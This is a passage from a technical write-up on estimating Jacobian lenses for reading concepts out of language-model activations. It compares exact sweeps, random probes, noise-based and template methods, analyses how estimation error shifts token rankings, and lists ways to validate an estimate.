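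| Swap brings the new answer into the top ten and removes the old one | 1.4% to 9.8% |
| The same swap with random directions | 0.8% to 1.6% |

The templates were therefore decent detectors, and the short list caused most of the missed readouts. But on some models they were barely better than random directions at changing the model's answer. Gong and colleagues' own method, which derives concept vectors from a fixed prompt and compares them through a J-lens, reached 15.7% to 59.0% on the same swaps. They were testing a competitor to their method, on different models and with a different measure of success, so the contrast with Anthropic's swaps needs some caution. Still, one would expect this pattern from vectors that reflect correlation more than causal effect.

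A template takes a few hundred forward passes per word. At 300 passes per word, the list of 12,700 words takes 3.8 million passes. That is about half the number of backward passes in a J-lens fit on 1,000 prompts for the running example, but 53 times the number in a ten-prompt fit. With 50-token passages and LMSYS's throughput, the forward passes take about 20 GPU-hours on K3, not counting the cost of writing the passages. For Qwen3.6-27B, Gong and colleagues report 20 to 30 hours on an A100 and $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for the model that wrote the text.

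### Adding Gaussian noise to the activations

Regression on recorded activations uses the natural differences between texts as perturbations. A researcher can instead add Gaussian noise to an activation, drawn independently of the other positions, and keep everything else fixed. This removes both sources of bias.

Let F(h) be the later output for one text, as a function of the activation h, and let ξ be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. Averaging over noise of size s gives a smoothed function $F_s(h) = \mathbb{E}[F(h + s\xi)]$. Applying Stein's lemma to the noise gives its Jacobian exactly:

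$$J_{F_s}(h) = \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(h+s\xi)\,\xi^\top\big].$$

This holds for any s, but $F_s$ only approximates F. For F(x) = x³, the smoothed derivative is 3x² + 3s², which approaches the true derivative, 3x², as the noise s shrinks.

The variance is the problem. If F is nearly linear over the range of the noise, the average of k samples has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{1}{k}\left[(d+1)\,\|J\|_F^2 + \frac{d\,\|F(h)\|^2}{s^2}\right].$$

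The second term comes from the part of the output that doesn't respond to the noise, and it explodes as s shrinks. If J has the same norm as the identity and the noise vector is typically 1% as long as the output, the second term is 10,000 times the first. Running the model with both +sξ and −sξ removes it:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \frac{F(h+s\xi_i) - F(h-s\xi_i)}{2s}\,\xi_i^\top.$$

Each fraction is a central finite difference. *JaRS* (2026) uses such differences along fixed directions to get Jacobian-vector products from an image generator without a backward pass. The rest of the method is the outer-product estimator with Gaussian probes, which has a squared relative error of (d + 1)/k. In the running example, reaching an error of 10% on one text takes 200 times as much arithmetic as computing the exact Jacobian.

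Random noise is also a poor choice among forward-only methods. Finite differences along all 7,168 coordinates recover the whole matrix from 14,336 runs, apart from errors due to curvature and rounding. At LMSYS's throughput, that would take about 12 GPU-minutes for one layer and one 128-token prompt, but rounding errors from the serving software's low-precision arithmetic could easily exceed the differences being measured.

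Noise is more clearly useful when the exact derivative leaves out an effect, such as that of switching between experts in a mixture-of-experts model like K3. The smoothed function includes the average effect of switching, but the noise has to be large enough to keep the resulting jumps from dominating the variance.

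## How estimation error changes the readings

Someone who uses the lens sees a short list of words, so an error in the matrix matters only when it changes that list. Let the estimated Jacobian be J + E, where E is the error. For an activation h and a token with unembedding vector w, the score is

$$w^\top (J+E)\,h = w^\top J h + w^\top E h,$$

and the last term is the error in the score. The final rescaling multiplies all scores by the same factor, so a lower token overtakes a higher one only if their errors differ by more than the gap between their true scores.

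### From matrix error to word order

In one example, the hidden size is 10,000 and J is the identity, whose Frobenius norm is 100. An activation of length 10 gives token A a score of 3 and token B a score of 2. Their unembedding vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

Suppose every entry of E is 0.01 or −0.01, with independent random signs. E then has norm 100, which is a relative error of 100%. These small errors mostly cancel in the scores. The error in A's lead has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2 × 10, or about 0.14. The lead itself is 1, so A stays ahead.

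Now let E be 0.2 times the outer product of B's unembedding vector and the activation's direction. Its norm is 0.2, a relative error of 0.2%. But it adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to B's score and nothing to A's, so B now leads 4 to 3. Transformers are vulnerable to this kind of error because a few activation coordinates are often far larger than the rest. An error aligned with those coordinates can raise or lower the same tokens' scores in many readouts.

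If the error is spread evenly, the same relative error affects the readings less in a larger model. Here a token's score is the cosine between its unembedding vector and Jh, and ε is the relative error in the estimate of J. If J stretches h by a typical factor, the noise in the cosine has a standard deviation of ε/√d. The table applies this to the running example, which has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens.

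| Relative error | Typical noise in a cosine | Largest noise over the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (ten prompts, if they vary as in the DeepSeek Coder fit) | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| 850% (100 random vectors on one Jacobian) | 0.10 | 0.45 |

A token with a cosine of 0.2 stands out in the first two rows but is lost among random words in the third. This may partly explain why ten prompts were enough for useful readouts on Sonnet 4.5, although differences between prompts are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

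*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a case in which similar vectors gave different readouts. Over about 20 layers, the average cosine between a token's J-lens and logit-lens vectors rose from near zero to about 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely agreed on the top token in those layers.

### The error in a single token's score

For the same number of backward passes, an exact sweep of a few prompts has a smaller Frobenius error than random probes on many prompts. For an individual token the order can reverse. Let $x_i = J_i h$ be the image of the activation under the Jacobian of prompt i, and let $s_i = w \cdot x_i$ be the token's score on that prompt, with w of length one. With B backward passes, the exact sweep covers B/d prompts, and the variance of the average score is d Var(s)/B. With k fresh Gaussian probes on each of n = B/k prompts, it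 is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}{B} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{n}.$$

If k is much smaller than d, random probes do better for any token whose variance between prompts exceeds roughly 1/d of the mean squared length of x. Tokens that some prompts promote strongly and others don't easily meet this condition.

Rotating through the coordinates, with a different set of k on each prompt, does better still. For an unembedding vector spread over many coordinates, the variance is about

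$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar x\|^2}{B} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{n}.$$

Suppose the hidden size is 4,096 and the estimate uses 32,000 passes. The average of x has length 1, and the prompts are scattered around it at a typical distance of 1. The relevant token has a true score of 0.3, and its score varies by 0.3 between prompts. The ordinary token has a true score of zero and an average share of the scatter.

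| Use of 32,000 passes | Error, relevant token | Error, ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sweep of 7.8 prompts | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| 32 Gaussian probes on each of 1,000 prompts | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 32 coordinates in rotation on each of 1,000 prompts | 0.011 | 0.006 |

These values are calculated, and it is not known how much the scores of real tokens vary between prompts. If they vary this much, a researcher who can run only a few passes should spread them over many texts and use coordinates rather than random vectors.

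### Noise averages out, truncation doesn't

Unbiased noise changes with every new set of probes or prompts, so averaging reduces it. A low-rank copy instead removes the same directions from every readout. Ostrow and colleagues write the lens vector of token q as a mixture of singular directions,

$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot w_q)\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the input and output directions and $\sigma_i$ the singular values. A rank-r copy drops every term after the first r. Tokens whose unembedding vectors lie mostly along weak output directions lose most of their lens vectors.

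For the Jacobian with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), a token with unembedding vector (0, 1) has the lens vector (−4, 3). The rank-one copy has rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), so the token's lens vector becomes zero. On the activation (−4, 3), the full Jacobian gives the token a score of 25, but the copy gives 0. The score stays at 0 when more prompts are added, unless they change which directions are strongest.

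### Probes, prompts and the limits of a linear map

| Source of error | Remedy | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few probes | More probes | Refit with new probes on the same prompts |
| Too few or unusual prompts | More prompts, or a filter for outliers | Refit on new prompts |
| One linear map for a nonlinear model | A closer target layer, or another method | Test an exact lens on known concepts |

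One unusual prompt can contribute more to the average Jacobian than many ordinary ones. Suppose per-prompt Jacobians typically have norm 1 and their average has norm 0.45, as the scatter estimated for DeepSeek Coder would imply. If one of 100 prompts has a Jacobian of norm 20, it contributes a matrix of norm 0.2 to the average, nearly half the average's norm.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging over 1,000 prompts may still leave a sizeable error. It fits lenses to Huginn, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, and to a Qwen model for comparison. By the end of the fits, the running averages moved by at most 1.6% for Huginn and about 0.5% for Qwen. If these are the shifts from the last prompt, the errors in the averages are √1,000 times larger, up to 51% for Huginn and about 16% for Qwen.

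Using more prompts doesn't reduce the mismatch between a linear map and a nonlinear model. A lens applies the same map to every text, whereas each of Golden's near-exact linear maps fits only one. The mismatch tends to grow with the number of layers the map covers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* first aimed every lens at the end of the whole computation, then switched to lenses aimed at the ends of individual loops.

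### What averaging keeps

Ostrow and colleagues explain the effect of averaging by splitting each Jacobian into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to one context. Let M be the largest singular value of the shared part, and assume that the specific parts are typically no larger than M. Let η measure how much two contexts' specific responses to the same nudge overlap, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1. After averaging over all contexts, the remaining specific part is at most √η M.

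By the same argument, with only n prompts, the typical leftover in any one direction is at most about $M\sqrt{\eta + 1/n}$. At η = 0.01, that is 33% of M for ten prompts, 14% for 100 and 10% for 1,000. Adding prompts after the first hundred would therefore help little at that η. This is consistent with the modest gains Anthropic saw, but nobody has measured η in a large model.

The reliability of the lens's singular directions also depends on the size of the estimation error and the gaps between singular values. By Weyl's inequality, an error whose largest singular value is e moves each singular value by at most e. By Wedin's theorem, it rotates the space of the top k input directions by an angle whose sine is at most e/(Δ − e), where Δ is the gap between the kth singular value and the next. If those two singular values are 10 and 5 and e is 1, the sine is at most 1/4, which is an angle of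 about 14 degrees. If they are 10 and 9, the theorem gives no guarantee. Token scores don't depend on these gaps, so they can be accurate even when the singular directions are arbitrary.

Averaging can also flatten a spectrum. Suppose every prompt's Jacobian has the same singular directions, with the singular values 8, 1 and 0 assigned to them in random order. The best rank-one approximation of any single Jacobian has an error of 12%. As more prompts are averaged, the mean's singular values all approach 3, and the error of its best rank-one approximation approaches 82%. Ostrow and colleagues construct a general version of this example to show that a mean Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages.

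The comparison of mean and individual Jacobians in four open models used 768 exact matrices per model, from 96 texts that included code, poems, recipes, contracts and Wikipedia articles in six languages. The leading singular directions and the singular values of the mean both differ visibly from those of the individual matrices. Each matrix covered only the effect one token ahead, whereas the lens also averages over longer distances.

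### Anthropic's recipe variants

Anthropic's researchers tested five recipes for the lens on Sonnet 4.5, each with the mean and with the median of every matrix entry. The options included:

- stopping at the last layer or the one before it,
- freezing attention patterns, so that a nudge changes what attention moves between positions but not where it looks,
- counting only the effect on the same position, or only the effect on later ones.

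They also considered filters that drop prompts or positions with outlying norms. The results varied little, though taking the mean and stopping one layer early recovered intermediate concepts slightly better, and freezing attention could increase the effect of removing a concept's direction. Restricting the kind of text or skipping the first few tokens did not meaningfully improve the results.

Some of these choices affect which estimators are possible. Frozen attention makes forward mode easier, because the tangent of the attention output is then the attention weights times the tangent of the values. A stock attention kernel can compute this product if it receives the tangent in place of the values. Taking a median makes estimation harder, because the median isn't linear and sketches of the per-prompt matrices can't be combined into a sketch of it. An exact median over 1,000 prompts would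 require about 19 terabytes of matrices for the 92 layers of the running example. Filtering outlier prompts is much easier, since a few probes are enough to estimate the norm of each prompt's matrix.

Departing from the plain average can also improve a lens. Yan and colleagues measured the squared norm of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. They rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs, using the same 200 texts, and counted the layer and position combinations where the correct concept was among the top ten tokens.

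| Pairs used | Average count over six tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| All except same-position pairs | 15.0 |

The gain was largest on multilingual prompts, and multi-step questions showed a slight loss. The filtered lens is a biased estimate of the average Jacobian by the Frobenius norm, but it recovers more of the concepts. It also takes more computation, because the standard backward pass sums over all target positions. Selecting pairs requires separate passes for each target, up to 128 times as many for a 128-token text.

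Other variants change what the lens measures. Ostrow and colleagues propose weighting later positions by a wave so that the lens favors information that changes from token to token. The method worked as predicted on their small transformers. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models in two versions, one of which uses a modified backward pass.

### Two unfavorable results on GPT-2

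On GPT-2 medium, the raw J-lens agreed with the model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens did. Adding a multiple λ of the identity to J improved the agreement at every layer. The new score is

$$w^\top (J + \lambda I)\,h = w^\top J h + \lambda\, w^\top h,$$

a weighted sum of the J-lens and logit-lens scores. As λ grows, the readout approaches that of the logit lens, so some improvement on this test was to be expected. At layer 12, though, the combination scored 0.294 and the logit lens only 0.275, so the Jacobian contributed something useful there. These results come from one model and one measure, with some samples as small as 32. They also don't show whether the change helps to recover intermediate concepts. On Anthropic's own models, the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token and the best at finding those concepts.

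A separate attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 failed more broadly. On 60 held-out prompts, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer the two were nearly equal, with a rank of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the following five tokens, by 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small. One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

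The logit lens's lead is probably not due to too few prompts, since increasing the number from 30 to 150 changed almost nothing. The code also seems correct, since its derivatives matched finite differences to within one part in a million and setting J to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly. The choice of positions mattered much more. Skipping the first 32 tokens of each text improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did better at every layer. On Sonnet 4.5, skipping early tokens made no meaningful difference.

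The replication is good evidence against using the J-lens to predict upcoming tokens in GPT-2. But we can't conclude from it that the lens fails to find intermediate concepts, because neither test measured this. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and model size seems to matter. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the J-lens did better. At layer 19, its top token matched the model's top token 11% of the time, compared with 3% for the logit lens.

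The replication also found that rank-based tests can mislead. With all but the largest 1% of the entries of J set to zero, the J-lens appeared to win at seven of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to coordinates with unusually large activations, and common tokens rank well on average regardless of the text.

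### Low precision and expert routing

There is little evidence on how low-precision arithmetic affects a lens. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* starts from four-bit weights, computes in a 16-bit format and accumulates the results in 32 bits. Its two half-lenses agree closely, but they use the same weights and arithmetic, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of rounding. The fit has no full-precision lens for comparison. On the running example, a researcher could repeat 20 backward passes on one prompt at higher precision and compare the vectors. At the measured rate, the original 20 passes take 52 seconds, and the higher-precision ones would take longer.

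The Inkling fit doesn't test the effect of expert routing either. An exact derivative is calculated with each token's experts held fixed, but adding a concept to an activation may switch some of them. Comparing the derivative's prediction with the actual effect of a realistically sized change would show the combined error from switching and curvature.

### Checking an estimate

Each of these tests finds errors that the others can miss.

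1. Test the code on a small model. With J set to the identity, the lens should reproduce the logit lens exactly, and at the target layer the summed Jacobian should be the identity. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, compared its code with Anthropic's on a shared model and found agreement to 10⁻⁸. Such a strict standard is useful because bugs can look like noise. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, using the neighboring layer by mistake still gave a cosine of 0.96 with the correct lens.

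2. Compare products with finite differences, at several step sizes and in high precision. The GPT-2 replication needed 64-bit arithmetic for this, because the large activations in late layers drowned out small differences at 32 bits.

3. Fit two lenses on separate halves of the prompts, subtract the identity if the residual path contributes it, and compare them. For random methods, also repeat the fit on the same prompts with new probes, which isolates the probing error. The result gives a noise floor for other comparisons. Two Olmo lenses fitted on different prompts had a cosine of 0.987, while lenses 1,814 training steps apart had 0.974, so training probably caused some of that difference.

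4. On a small model, compare the estimate's top ten tokens with those of an exact lens, over several hundred activations from new texts. A second exact lens, fitted on different prompts, shows how much agreement to expect. Overlap on commas and common words should count for little.

5. Swap or remove concepts and check whether the model's answers change as predicted, with random directions as a control. *JLence* removed the 40 leading singular directions of the J-lens from the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 36%, but removing an equally large random subspace lowered it by 32%. Without the control, the first number would have looked like evidence that these directions carry the model's reasoning.

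The lens must also be fitted to the model being studied. The public lens for Gemma came from the base model, but *Silent Dissent* studied the instruction-tuned version, so it fitted a new lens to that version on 100 texts.

### Estimators without a published test

Researchers have run most of these tests on exact lenses with few prompts, and have run readout and swap tests on the template lens. For random probes, the best evidence comes from vision. Saini and colleagues' lens ranked 153 image changes with the same pixel error by their effect on the model's output, and did so far better than the raw change in early features. But that lens estimates the average of $J^\top J$, so the result doesn't apply to a rebuilt average Jacobian.

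For language models, the following estimates have no published comparison with an exact lens:

- the outer-product estimator, including Kameshr's lenses for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B if they use it,
- the randomized low-rank lens in *J-CoT*,
- generalized Nyström and low-rank plus diagonal sketches,
- direct regression of later residual-stream vectors on earlier ones.

A basic comparison of estimated and exact vectors needs few passes. In the running example, computing the exact vectors for 100 tokens on ten prompts takes 43 minutes on one machine. An estimate built from the same ten prompts should reproduce those vectors.
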